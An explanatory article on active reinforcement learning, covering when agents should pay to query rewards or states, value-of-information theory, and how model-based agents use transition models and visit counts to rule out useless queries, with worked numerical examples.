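# How Model-Based and Model-Free Agents Decide What to Ask: Active Querying and the Value of Questions

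## What is a query, and how do model-based and model-free agents differ?

Active querying is the problem of deciding when to give up reward for information. An agent (a robot, a program, or a team running an experiment) acts in an environment, collects rewards, and can request facts that it would not otherwise see. Each request is a query, and a query cost is subtracted from the agent's rewards each time it asks. An agent that asks too much therefore ends up with less reward, while one that asks too little may never find out which actions are good.

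Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, illustrate the problem with a medical trial of two treatments. Neither treatment costs much to give, but the trial spends another £5,000 every time doctors assess how a patient has responded. Should the trial continue if, after 200 patients, the two average results differ by only a tiny amount?

Evaluating those 200 patients has already cost £1 million, and at some point one more evaluation is not worth another £5,000. The standard mathematics for such trials leaves out this cost. It treats the trial as a bandit, a repeated choice between options with unknown average payoffs, in which the decision to keep exploring depends only on the estimated gap between the options. It also treats choosing a treatment and measuring its result as a single decision, although the doctors could decide them separately,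 since a patient may recover whether or not anyone measures the result.

### A corridor with a choice at the end

The terms in this section come from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards by trial and error, and a small example is enough to introduce them. A robot starts on square A of a corridor. From A it can only go forward to B, and from B only forward to C. At C it can turn left or right, and either turn ends the walk. Each forward move earns 1 point, the left turn earns 2 and the right turn earns 5. The robot knows none of these numbers when it starts.

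The state is the square the robot stands on, an action is a move, and the reward is the points for that move. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. Only C offers a choice, so if we leave out policies that choose at random, the robot has two to compare, left at C or right at C. An episode is one walk from A to the end, and the return is the total reward over the episode, which is 4 points for left and 7 for right. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) also defines these terms for tasks that never end, where rewards count for less the later they come, but the corridor is short enough not to need this.

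The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected total future reward from taking that action and acting well afterwards. At C, the left turn has a Q-value of 2 and the right turn has 5. Going forward from B has a Q-value of 6, which is 1 for the move plus 5 for the better turn, and going forward from A has 7. An agent with correct Q-values can act well just by taking the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

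An agent's transition model is its knowledge of which states can follow each action and how likely each is. In the corridor, moving forward from A always leads to B, but on a slippery floor it might lead to B nine times in ten. The agent's belief is its probability distribution over whatever it does not know, and each answer updates it. The robot might start out believing that the right turn is equally likely to give a reward of 0 or 5, then learn which is true from a single look. When rewards vary from visit to visit, the belief changes more slowly. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview*, works through an example with rewards of either 0 or 1, where the belief reduces to running counts of successes and failures. If both counts start at one, the agent expects success half the time, and after one success it expects success two times in three.

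### What each agent stores and updates

*Reinforcement Learning: A Survey* (Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, 1996) defines a model-free agent as one that learns how to act without learning a model, and a model-based agent as one that learns a model and uses it to work out how to act.

In the corridor, the model-free robot keeps four numbers, one Q-value for each possible move, and no map. After each step it corrects one of them. The best-known rule for this is Q-learning:

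new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + η × [r + best Q(s′) − old Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward the robot just received, s′ is the state it has reached, and "best Q(s′)" is its highest current Q-value for that state (0 once the walk is over). The robot moves its old estimate part of the way toward the value implied by the latest step. The step size η, between 0 and 1, sets how far.

The model-based robot records where each move led and what reward it gave. After a step, it updates only that move's record. It then plans by working backwards from the end of the corridor, recomputing every Q-value from the records.

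Suppose both robots start with all estimates at 0, see every reward, and happen to turn right each time, with η set to one half. Their Q-values, rounded to one decimal, then change as follows.

| Move | Correct Q-value | Model-free, after walk 1 | Model-free, after walk 2 | Model-free, after walk 3 | Model-based, after walk 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward from A | 7 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 7 |
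| Forward from B | 6 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.4 | 6 |
| Right at C | 5 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 4.4 | 5 |
| Left at C | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model-based robot's estimate for A reflects the 5 points at the end as soon as the first walk is over. The model-free robot's estimate for B begins to reflect them on the second walk, and its estimate for A on the third, both only in part. The comparison somewhat favors the model-based robot because it treats a single observation as accurate. This works here because the payoffs never vary. With noisy payoffs, it would have to average its observations, and its early averages could be well off.

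The model-based robot needs more memory and computation to achieve its speed. With S states and A actions, a table of Q-values holds S × A numbers, while a full transition table holds S × S × A. For 1,000 states and 10 actions, that is 10,000 numbers against 10 million. Chen and colleagues classify an algorithm as model-free if it needs substantially less memory than a full model. They report that model-based methods make the best possible use of limited data in all three data-collection settings they study, while standard Q-learning falls short in some regimes. Nobody yet knows whether a model-free method can match this everywhere and still use less memory.

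Model-based and model-free agents also behave differently. *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2018) describes a game in which a player picks one of two spaceships and then looks for treasure on the planet where it lands. Each ship has a different usual planet, where it flies 70% of the time, and otherwise it flies to the other planet. If a ship flies to its less usual planet and the player finds treasure there, a model-free learner picks the same ship again because that choice was rewarded. A model-based learner switches ships because the other one usually flies to that planet. People use both strategies, but they rely almost entirely on the model-free one when a second task occupies their working memory.

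For querying, the most important difference is what each agent can learn when a reward stays hidden. Suppose the robot moves from A to B and does not see the reward. The Q-learning rule needs r, so the model-free robot cannot update. (The Q-learner in Schulze and Evans's algorithm updates only on steps where the agent has queried the reward.) The model-based robot still records that forward leads from A to B. As Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020) point out in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, it can draw the whole map this way without making a single query, and in some problems the best agent does so before it asks about any reward. Once it has the map, it can work out that both forward moves are unavoidable and that every policy makes them equally often, so their rewards cannot favour left over right.

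### Kinds of query

An agent can pay to see several things:

- The reward for a move. The agent in *Beyond Optimism* (2024) can have a dedicated "ask" action for this, and the answer might come from a human expert or a measuring device.
- The current state. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects*, study a digital health program that sends people nudges to exercise. It can send a survey to find out how committed a user is at the moment, and then decide whether to nudge. A robot that switches on a power-hungry sensor to improve its picture of an unknown map is in much the same position.
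- The outcome of an action. An agent with a simulator can name any state and any action and get back a sample of what would happen next, without going there. Chen and colleagues use the term "generative model" for such a simulator.
- The judgement of a person, or the output of a tool. After each episode, the agent in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) picks out the states and actions about which it is most uncertain and asks for feedback on only those.

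People and tools overlap with the other items on the list because they are sources of answers rather than a separate thing to ask about. A doctor can supply a reward, for example, and a sensor can supply a state. But asking people brings its own difficulties. Frequent surveys burden the users of a health program and may make them less engaged later, so Gao and colleagues model the burden of a query as damage to future states rather than as a fixed penalty.

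They also explain why an agent eventually stops querying rewards but may have to query states for as long as it operates. Once it has seen enough rewards for a move, it can estimate the average accurately, and further queries add nothing. But states change by chance from one step to the next, so even an agent with a perfect transition model can't work out from last month's surveys how a user feels today.

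### Active reinforcement learning

Active reinforcement learning is the version of the problem in which the agent sees a reward only if it pays the query cost. Schulze and Evans define it by six components: the set of states S, the set of actions A, the transition function P, the reward function R, the horizon τ (how many steps the agent has in which to use its answers) and the query cost c, a constant greater than zero. The agent knows all of them at the start except P and R. At each step t it picks a pair (iₜ, aₜ). The second member, aₜ, is an ordinary action. The first, iₜ, is 1 if the agent pays to see the reward rₜ and 0 if it does not. The return is then

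Return = sum over all steps of (rₜ − iₜ × c)

The reward rₜ counts toward this sum whatever the value of iₜ. An agent that does something harmful without querying the reward still loses the points, even though it doesn't observe the loss. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a human supervisor who scores an agent's work and then leaves the room. The scores stop, but the task is the same, and the supervisor would still give the same scores if present. The paper studies a broader problem than active reinforcement learning, where querying always reveals the reward. In the broader problem, the agent may have to press a button or carry a certain item to see a reward, and some rewards may never be visible.

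Suppose each query in the corridor deducts c = 1 point. A robot that turns right and queries all three rewards gets 7 − 3 = 4 points, no more than a robot that turns left and asks nothing. If it queries only at C, it gets 6. A robot that already knew the corridor would turn right, never ask, and get 7. Within a single walk, a query only loses points, because the answer arrives after the move. A query can be worthwhile only through its value of information, the expected gain from being able to act on the answer in later walks.

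Formally, the agent's list of actions doubles, since it can move left or right with or without a look at the reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Action-Triggered Observations* (2025) does the same for queries about the state, giving each action an observing and a non-observing variant and including the query cost in the reward. Active reinforcement learning differs from standard theory because the agent observes transitions for free with every move but must pay to observe rewards. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, assume throughout that the learner knows the reward function and has to discover only the transitions.

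The name recalls active learning in classification, where a program chooses which examples a person should label. The aim is to get accurate labels with as little labelling as possible, and the basic rule is to ask about the examples on which the program's predictions are least certain. Murphy describes this aim as learning a whole function rather than finding where it is highest. The robot in the corridor doesn't need the whole function. Suppose it had no idea whether the move from A earns a reward of −10 or 10. A program designed to build an accurate table of rewards would ask about that move first, since nothing else in the corridor is so uncertain. But the answer wouldn't help the robot, because it has to make that move anyway.

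This form of the problem comes from a short paper that David Krueger, Jan Leike, Owain Evans and John Salvatier wrote for a 2016 workshop at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. They posted it to arXiv in 2020, and later papers cite it under either year. Epshteyn, Vogel and DeJong had already used the name in 2008 for agents that study the transitions to which the best policy is most sensitive. Krueger and colleagues had in mind tasks such as driving in a busy city or holding a conversation, where people can judge what an agent does but would struggle to write the reward function in advance. A person can score the agent's actions as they occur, so no one has to score actions that never come up, but the labour can still be expensive.

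They made two simplifying assumptions: the answer arrives at once, and the agent can ask only about the move it is making now, not about past or imagined ones. Both assumptions are restrictive when people provide the answers. Keeping somebody on call is itself costly, and an agent that acts much faster than a human can't get instant scores from one. On problems with more than one state, they tested only model-based agents. They left model-free agents to future work and expected that learning not to query unavoidable steps would be hard without a model.

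## When is an answer worth its cost?

An agent must decide whether to ask a question before it sees the answer, so it has to estimate the answer's value in advance. Statisticians worked out how to do this long before anyone applied the method to reinforcement learning. In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) studied decisions in which a person can run an experiment before choosing, and they called their method preposterior analysis. The person considers every result the experiment could give, finds the best choice after each one, and averages the expected payoffs of those choices, weighted by the probability of each result. The value of information is this average minus the expected payoff of choosing immediately.

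In symbols, let k be a possible answer, a an action and r(a) the reward from that action. Then

VOI = Σₖ P(k) × maxₐ E[r(a) | k] − maxₐ E[r(a)]

where E[r(a) | k] is the expected reward of a after the agent has updated its belief on k. Krueger and colleagues state the resulting rule for active reinforcement learning: query a reward if the value of the observation, over all the time that remains, is larger than c. Some language-model agents score their candidate questions with the same formula.

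Subtracting c from the value only makes sense if both are in the same unit. Raiffa and Schlaifer give the example of a clinic director deciding whether to adopt a new drug. The director can measure the final decision in patients cured, and the cost of testing by its effect on the number cured among the patients in the test. The subtraction also requires that each extra cure matter as much as the one before. For people who dislike risk, *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* distinguishes two definitions of the value of information, the rise in expected utility and the highest price worth paying for the information. The agents here maximize expected reward, and the cost of a query is subtracted from that reward, so the two definitions give the same number.

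### A trial of one drug

Suppose a clinic has an old drug that it knows cures half of its patients and a new drug with an unknown cure rate θ. Each patient is one episode. A cure earns 1 point, a failure earns 0, and the clinic loses c = 0.5 points each time it finds out whether a patient recovered. Its belief about θ is a Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution, which is like keeping counts of cures and failures that both start at one half. This belief puts more weight near 0 and 1 than in the middle, as if the clinic suspected that the drug works for nearly everyone or nearly no one.

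Before any testing, both drugs have an expected reward of 0.5. The clinic gives the new drug to one patient and pays to see the result. A cure brings the counts of cures and failures to 1.5 and 0.5, which raises the estimated cure rate to 1.5/2 = 0.75, while a failure lowers it to 0.25. The clinic considers these results equally likely. After a cure it switches to the new drug and expects 0.75 per patient, and after a failure it keeps the old drug and expects 0.5. The average is 0.625, a gain of 0.125 for each later patient.

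The test patient loses nothing in expectation, because the new drug looked as good as the old one when the clinic prescribed it. The only expected loss is therefore the 0.5 for the query. With m patients still to come, the result is worth 0.125 × m, so a single query is worthwhile only if more than four patients remain.

If the clinic could learn θ exactly, it would use the new drug whenever θ is above one half, gaining θ − 0.5 per patient in those cases and 0 in the others. The density of the Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution is 1/(π√(θ(1 − θ))), and integrating (θ − 0.5) times this density from 0.5 to 1 gives 1/(2π), or about 0.159 per patient. This is the value of perfect information, while the 0.125 is the value of sample information from one noisy result. That result provides almost four-fifths of the value of perfect information only because the clinic started out so unsure. If the clinic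 had already seen enough patients to hold a Beta(50, 50) belief, its estimate would still be 0.5, but one more result would move the estimate by only about half a percentage point. The query would then need more than 202 later patients to be worthwhile.

The value of perfect information is often easier to calculate than the value of a sample, and it is an upper limit on what any sample can be worth. Raiffa and Schlaifer use this limit to cap the size of an experiment before working out the best size. They define the opportunity loss of a choice as the payoff missed by not making the best choice for the true state of the world. The expected opportunity loss of choosing now equals the value of perfect information. With 20 patients to come, that is about 3.2 points, so a plan to collect seven results at 0.5 points each, or 3.5 in total, must lose on average.

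*The Value of Information and Control*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, describes an agent that has to decide whether to call the fire department. The agent learns about the fire alarm only indirectly, from a report that people are leaving the building. Hearing the alarm directly would raise its expected utility from −22.6 to −6.3, a gain of 16.3. That gain is the most an alarm relay could be worth to the agent, so a relay that costs 20 is a bad purchase even if it never fails.

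### When the answer cannot change the choice

Suppose one action, a*, is best after every possible answer. The first term of the formula is then Σₖ P(k) × E[r(a*) | k], which equals E[r(a*)] because averaging an expectation over all the answers gives the expectation before asking. No other action beats a* after any answer, so none beats it on average, and a* is also the best action now. The second term is therefore also E[r(a*)], and the value of information is zero.

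Conversely, if an answer has no value, the agent can settle on one action in advance and be right to keep it whatever it hears. Let a* be the best action now. After each possible answer, the agent gains some amount by switching from a* to the action that is then best, and this gain is never negative. The value of information is the average of these gains, weighted by the probability of each answer. If the average is zero, the gain must be zero for every answer that has a chance of occurring, so the agent can keep a*.

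An answer can change beliefs a great deal and still be worthless. If the old drug cured 80% of patients, one cure with the new drug would raise its estimated cure rate from 0.5 to 0.75, and the clinic would still prescribe the old drug, as it would after a failure. The new drug still has roughly a 30% chance of being the better one, and learning its cure rate θ exactly would be worth about 0.039 extra cures per patient. A better measurement may therefore have value even when one noisy sample has none. If even perfect information would have no value, the question is not worth asking in any form.

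### Can a free answer do harm?

The comparison with a* also shows that the value of information cannot be negative. An agent that asks can ignore the answer and take a*, so after each answer its best option is at least as good as a*. It therefore does at least as well on average as an agent that never asks. Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* compares this to a government that can either set one tax regime for the whole country or choose the best regime for each state. Choosing state by state can't produce less in total, because the government could choose the same regime everywhere.

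I. J. Good published this result in a 1967 note. He was responding to the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence if every probability is relative to some body of evidence. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces earlier versions of the argument. Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in a note he never published, Hosiasson published a related argument in 1931, and Leonard Savage proved the theorem independently in 1954.

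Good's theorem is about expectations, so a particular answer can still mislead. A new drug that cures 40% of patients may happen to cure the one patient in the test. The clinic would then switch to it and do worse than before. The theorem implies only that the clinic, judging by its beliefs before the test, should not expect such losses to outweigh the gains.

The proof assumes, among other things, that asking does not change anything the agent cares about. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure it is dry. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, describes a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography who can first find out who the villain is. The information is free, but it spoils the novel. Surveys that annoy the users of a health program violate the same assumption.

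The agent must also expect to use the answer properly. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who believes that his captor will make him update on the opposite of whatever an experiment shows, and a compulsive loser who updates correctly and then picks the worst available act. Both have good reason to avoid free information. According to Skyrms, the agent can follow any updating rule as long as, roughly, it trusts the coming change in its beliefs, so that its present belief is the average of the beliefs it might hold afterwards. A learner that overreacts to a single noisy reward doesn't meet this condition, and may well do worse after seeing the reward than it would have done without it.

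Ahmed and Salow question a less obvious assumption, that the agent can tell exactly what it has learned. In their example, the hand of an unmarked clock points in one of 60 directions, and an observer can judge its position only to within one step either way. The observer can buy two bets at 60 cents each. One pays $1 if the hand is on an odd number, and the other pays $1 if it is on an even number. Without looking, the observer should buy neither. If the hand is at 53, a look reveals only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of these three numbers are even, so the observer buys the even bet and loses. The same thing happens at every position, so an observer who looks always loses 60 cents, even though the look itself is free.

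Philosophers disagree about whether evidence can work like this. An observer who knew that looking had left exactly 52, 53 and 54 as the hand's possible positions could work out that it was at 53. A program that records its sensor readings and has a correct model of the sensor can make that inference, so the clock example is less of a worry for it than for a person looking at the clock.

Other exceptions depend on how the agent evaluates its choices. Evidential decision theory rates an act by how good the news of performing it would be. Skyrms shows that an agent following this theory may refuse a free look into a box because looking would be a sign that the box is empty. Eichberger and Pasichnichenko (2025) find that information can have negative value for an agent without well-specified probabilities, depending on the agent's attitude to ambiguity.

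Active reinforcement learning avoids most of these problems by construction, because a query reveals the reward without changing the next state, and the agent knows exactly what it observed. The agent is most likely to violate the assumption of correct updating, since practical agents only approximate it.

### Uncertainty and value come apart

The amount of uncertainty an answer would remove is a simpler measure than the value of information, but the two can differ. Uncertainty is usually measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin.

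If the corridor robot believes that its unavoidable first move earns one of 16 equally likely amounts, seeing the reward would remove 4 bits of uncertainty but be worth nothing. Now suppose the robot knows that the left turn at C earns 2 points and the right turn earns 5, except that it thinks there is a 1% chance of a hole on the right, which would make it lose 1,000 points. A sensor could detect whether the hole is there, and its answer would remove only about 0.08 bits of uncertainty.

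Without the sensor, the expected reward for turning right is 0.99 × 5 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −5.05, so the robot turns left and gets 2. With the sensor, it turns right unless it detects a hole, and its expected reward is 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 2 = 4.97. The sensor's answer is therefore worth 4.97 − 2 = 2.97 points per walk, although it removes only a fiftieth as much uncertainty as the worthless answer.

Ronald Howard's 1966 paper *Information Value Theory* illustrated the value of information with a company bidding for a contract. The company wins if its bid is below the lowest rival bid, but it knows neither that bid nor its own costs. Howard asked how much it should pay a clairvoyant to reveal one of them. Suppose the costs are equally likely to fall anywhere between £0 and £1 million, and the lowest rival bid anywhere between £0 and £2 million. Without the clairvoyant, the company should bid £1.25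 million, which gives it a three-in-eight chance of winning and an expected profit of £281,250.

If the company knew the rival bid, it could bid just below that amount, or stay out when the amount was too low to cover its expected costs. This would double its expected profit. If it knew its own costs instead, it would change its bid by at most £250,000 and gain only about £10,400 on average. The rival bid's range is twice as wide as the range of the costs, which makes the bid only one bit more uncertain, but knowing the bid is worth 27 times as much.

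### Why values do not add up

A clairvoyant who revealed both the costs and the rival bid would add about £302,100 to the company's expected profit. This is about £10,400 more than the combined value of learning each separately, because knowing its costs helps the company more when it also knows the bid it has to beat.

Two answers can be worth nothing separately but still be valuable together. Suppose somebody tosses two fair coins out of sight, and an agent earns 1 point for guessing correctly whether they match. Without any information, it expects 0.5 points. Seeing one coin is worth 0, because the other is still equally likely to match it or not. Seeing both coins guarantees the point, so the pair is worth 0.5. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) uses the same structure with two experts who each see one coin, and calls their signals informational complements.

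Two answers can also be substitutes, meaning each is worth less once the agent has the other. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) gives the example of a commuter who can read a barometer or look at the clouds to decide whether to take an umbrella. In the textbook's fire-alarm problem, an agent that has only the report of people leaving will check for smoke at a cost of 20, but it never checks if it can hear the alarm directly.

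Choosing questions is much easier when their answers are substitutes, meaning that each answer is worth less the more the agent already knows. Under this property, called submodularity, the agent can repeatedly pick whichever question looks best at the moment and still get at least 63% of the value of the best possible selection of the same size. But Krause and Guestrin, in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2014), prove that the value of information for decisions isn't submodular in general. They explain that an agent may need several observations to be convinced to change its action.

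The clinic with the 80% drug is in this position. One result from the new drug has no value, because neither a cure nor a failure would change the prescription. Two results do have value, because there is a 37.5% chance that both are cures, which would raise the new drug's estimated cure rate to about 0.83. The clinic would then switch and expect 0.033 more cures per patient, so the pair is worth 0.0125 cures per later patient before any costs. A clinic that valued one result at a time would never start the test. Agents with one-step estimates stop asking too early because they make the same mistake.

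Uncertainty reduction is easier to optimize than decision value, which is probably the best argument for using it. It isn't always submodular either, as the two coins show, but *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2012) proves that it is when the observations are independent of one another given the quantities they depend on, as repeated readings from separate sensors often are. Krause and Guestrin's result for decision value holds even in simple models with that kind of independence. However, an agent that optimizes uncertainty reduction may still spend its budget on the first move of the corridor.

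### A test that needs only a diagram

An agent needs probabilities and rewards to calculate the value of an answer, but it can sometimes rule out a question using only a diagram of what affects what. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives a test for this. Its diagrams contain decisions, rewards and chance variables, joined by arrows from causes to effects. An arrow from a variable to a decision means that the agent sees that variable before it decides. A variable X has positive value of information, and the agent has an incentive to observe it, if the best expected reward the agent can achieve is strictly higher with an arrow from X to the decision than without one.

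For a diagram with a single decision, the test works as follows.

1. Check that X is not an effect of the decision. An agent can't see the consequences of its choice before it makes it.
2. Mark the decision and everything the agent already sees when it decides, apart from X.
3. Follow the arrows forward from the decision to a reward.
4. Look for a route from that reward to X. The route can go backward along arrows until it meets a marked variable, where it has to stop. At any unmarked variable it can turn and go forward. If it meets a marked variable while going forward, it can turn there and go backward again.

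If there is no such route from any reward that the decision can affect, observing X is worth nothing, whatever the probabilities and rewards are. Earlier researchers had proved this for variables that the agent sees. Everitt and colleagues also proved the converse, that if there is such a route, some choice of probabilities and rewards makes X worth observing.

Their main example is a program that recommends how many calories a person should eat to improve their fitness. The right amount depends on physical activity, which the program can't measure. It sees a step count from a fitness tracker and an estimate of walking distance, calculated from the step count with some added noise. The route starts at the recommendation, goes forward to fitness and then back to physical activity, so activity would be worth observing. From there the route can go forward to the step count, so that is worth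 observing too. It can't continue to the distance estimate, because the program already sees the step count, which is therefore marked, and a route that reaches a marked item this way has to turn back. The estimate isn't worth observing because it adds no information about activity beyond what the step count provides.

The rule about turning back at a marked variable covers a common situation. Suppose the program has no data on which firmware the tracker runs. Firmware has no effect on how active a person is, so this information would be useless on its own. But once the program has a count of 12,000 steps, the firmware would help show whether the tracker might be overcounting. The route runs forward from activity to the step count, then back to the firmware.

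If there is a route to a variable the agent can't currently see, such as physical activity, the agent could ask about that variable. Everitt and colleagues note that the agent may try to infer the variable from what it does see, or may find a way to observe it directly, as a company does when it orders another market analysis before making a decision.

The test is much better at ruling questions out than at picking good ones. In the coin-matching game, an arrow runs directly from each coin to the reward, so each coin passes, yet seeing only one coin is worth nothing. The diagram omits the probabilities that make a single coin useless. It also omits query costs, so asking about a variable that passes may still cost far more than the answer is worth.

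When there are several decisions, removing a useless arrow into one can make another arrow useless, so the test has to be repeated, removing arrows that fail, until none do. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) shows that this repeated test finds every variable whose value can be ruled out from the diagram alone, provided the agent can work out its decisions one at a time. The result doesn't cover an agent's memory of its own past decisions. An agent that needs to know later what it did can fix that choice in advance, so the memory may have no value even though it passes the test.

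## How does a model of transitions show which queries matter?

An agent can use a transition model to work out how often each policy would make each move, and so judge how much a particular reward matters to its choice. A reward can favour one policy over another only if one of them collects it more often. A diagram of causes and effects can rule out some questions, but the agent can't use it to judge how much a reward matters.

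### Counting visits

Let R(s, a) be the average reward for taking action a in state s, and let μ(s, a) be the expected number of times a policy takes that action in that state during one episode. At any given step, the policy's expected reward is the sum, over all states and actions, of the probability that it is making that move times R(s, a). Adding up all the steps gives the expected return. If we then collect the terms for each move, R(s, a) is multiplied by the sum of its probabilities over all steps, which is μ(s, a). So for a policy π,

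expected return of π = Σ μ_π(s, a) × R(s, a)

and for two policies π and π′,

difference in expected return = Σ [μ_π(s, a) − μ_π′(s, a)] × R(s, a)

If both policies make a move equally often, the bracket is zero and the reward for that move doesn't affect the comparison, however large it is. If this holds for every pair of policies, the move is unavoidable, and learning its reward can't change which policy is best. Krueger and colleagues give the example of the starting board in chess, which occurs exactly once per game, so a reward for being in that position adds the same amount to every way of playing.

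The visits depend only on the policy and the transition model. To calculate them, the agent starts with probability 1 on the first state, uses the model to spread that probability over the possible next states, and repeats this until the episode ends, adding up the probability of each move. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes calculating the expected return in two steps. The first turns a policy into visits without using the rewards, and the second multiplies the visits by the rewards. An agent with a transition model can therefore complete the first step before it makes any queries.

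A move's reward cancels if every policy makes that move the same number of times on average, even if that number isn't one. Suppose the corridor floor is slippery and the robot's first move fails one time in ten, leaving it on square A. The robot then makes that move 1.11 times per walk on average, whether it plans to turn left or right at the end, so the reward still cancels. But suppose a door at C let the robot go back for a second lap before turning. A policy that used the door would make both forward moves twice, so their rewards would matter even though every policy would still make them at least once.

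In tasks where later rewards count for less, the timing has to match too. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses a version of μ that gives less weight to later visits. A toll charged at the second step of one route and the tenth step of another would cancel in a plain count of visits, but not in this weighted count.

An agent can find every unavoidable step by planning with made-up rewards. It gives one step a reward of 1 and every other step a reward of 0, then works out the best policy. That policy's return is the largest number of times any policy takes the step. Planning again with a reward of −1 for the step gives the smallest number. If the two numbers are equal, the step is unavoidable. The agent has to plan twice for each step, which may be slow in a large problem, but it doesn't need any queries.

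### Late Fork and Early Fork

Schulze and Evans use two small environments to show how the position of a choice affects which rewards are worth querying. In Late Fork, the agent makes a series of forced moves and then chooses between two actions. The corridor is a Late Fork with two forced moves. In Early Fork, the agent chooses first, and every later move on its route is forced. The table shows the expected visits in a Late Fork with two forced moves and an Early Fork with three moves on each route.

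| Environment | Move | Visits if the agent goes left | Visits if it goes right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late Fork | Each of the two forced moves | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Late Fork | Left turn | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Late Fork | Right turn | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Early Fork | Each of the three moves on the left route | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Early Fork | Each of the three moves on the right route | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In Late Fork, only the two actions at the fork are worth querying. In Early Fork, the agent has no choice after its first move, but the reward for every move affects how the two routes compare, so every reward may be worth querying. A reward in a state where the agent has no choice is therefore still relevant if an earlier choice affects how often the agent reaches that state, and irrelevant otherwise.

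We can value a query in Late Fork the same way as a result in the drug trial, which was worth 0.125 points for each later patient. Suppose the robot knows that the left turn earns a point half the time, but doesn't know the probability that the right turn earns one. Its belief about this probability is Beta(0.5, 0.5), the same as the clinic's belief about the new drug, and it loses 0.5 points for each query. Seeing the reward for one right turn raises the expected reward of every later walk by 0.125 points, while seeing the reward for a forced move does not raise it.

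With 20 walks to come, a robot that queries only the right turn gains 2.5 points and loses 0.5 for the query, a net gain of 2 points. If it queries all three moves on that walk, it learns nothing more that it can use and loses 1.5 points, which halves the net gain. It would then need more than 12 later walks to come out ahead, instead of more than four. With nine forced moves before the fork, it would need more than 40 if it queried every move.

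Schulze and Evans ran their planning algorithm on this environment for 20 episodes, with both turns unknown. It queried only at the fork, never on the forced moves. This held even when the algorithm was given the actions available in each state but not where they led, so an agent may not need a complete transition model to rule out some queries.

In Early Fork, suppose the agent knows that the left route earns 1.5 points on average. Each of the three moves on the right route earns a point with its own unknown probability, and the agent has the same belief about each probability as before. Both routes then have an expected reward of 1.5. Querying one of these moves is worth 0.125 per later episode, as at the late fork. Querying two is also worth only 0.125 in total, because a good first answer puts the right route ahead by 0.25, and a bad second answer can only bring it level. Querying all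 three is worth 0.1875.

With 20 episodes to come and a query cost of 0.5 points, one query gives a net gain of 2 points, two give 1.5 and three give 2.25. An agent that judged each query separately would stop after the first. The best plan is to make two queries and add a third only if the first two answers disagree, for an expected net gain of 2.5 points. The agent can use the visits to identify which rewards could matter, but it still has to work out which combination of queries to make.

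### How far a reward can move the choice

Many moves lie between the extremes in the table, because policies often make them at slightly different rates. Suppose the agent's favourite policy is ahead of a rival by g points, and an answer changes its estimate of one reward by δ. If the reward has no bearing on any others, the new lead is

g + (μ_favourite − μ_rival) × δ

The agent switches to the rival only if the lead falls below zero. With a single rival, the value of the query is the average amount by which the lead falls below zero, counting answers that leave it positive as 0. In the Late Fork example, g is 0, the visits differ by 1 and δ is either 0.25 or −0.25, so the value is again 0.125.

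Suppose a delivery robot's favourite route crosses a certain bridge on 90% of trips, and a rival route crosses it on 80%. An answer that lowers the bridge's estimated reward by 10 points reduces the favourite's lead by 1 point, so it can't change the robot's choice if the lead is 2. Krueger and colleagues recommend never querying steps that are unavoidable or hard to avoid. This is a sensible shortcut when rewards are of similar size, but too strong as a general rule. If an answer could reveal a hazard that lowers the bridge's reward by 1,000 points, the query could matter, because the same difference in visits would reduce the lead by 100 points.

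Even among the moves that policies make at different rates, some information is irrelevant. If both turns in the corridor earned one extra point, the better turn would stay the same, so the robot needs to know only the difference between their rewards. Karwowski and colleagues generalize this result. With S states and A actions in each state, there are S × A rewards, but changing the policy can alter the visits in only S × (A − 1) independent ways. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, there are 10,000 rewards but only 9,000 independent ways to alter the visits. In the corridor, subtracting the three states from the four possible moves leaves one independent change, switching from left to right.

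They also use this fact to tell when two sets of rewards amount to the same task. If we write each set as a list of numbers and remove the part that no change of policy can affect, the two sets rank all policies in the same order exactly when the remaining lists are proportional. An agent doesn't need the full ranking, because it only has to find the best policy.

### Frequent visits are a poor guide

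How often an agent collects a reward can be a poor guide to whether that reward is worth querying. In Late Fork, the simpler rule of querying the most frequently collected rewards favours the forced moves, since the robot makes them on every walk. This rule can also miss important states that the agent rarely enters.

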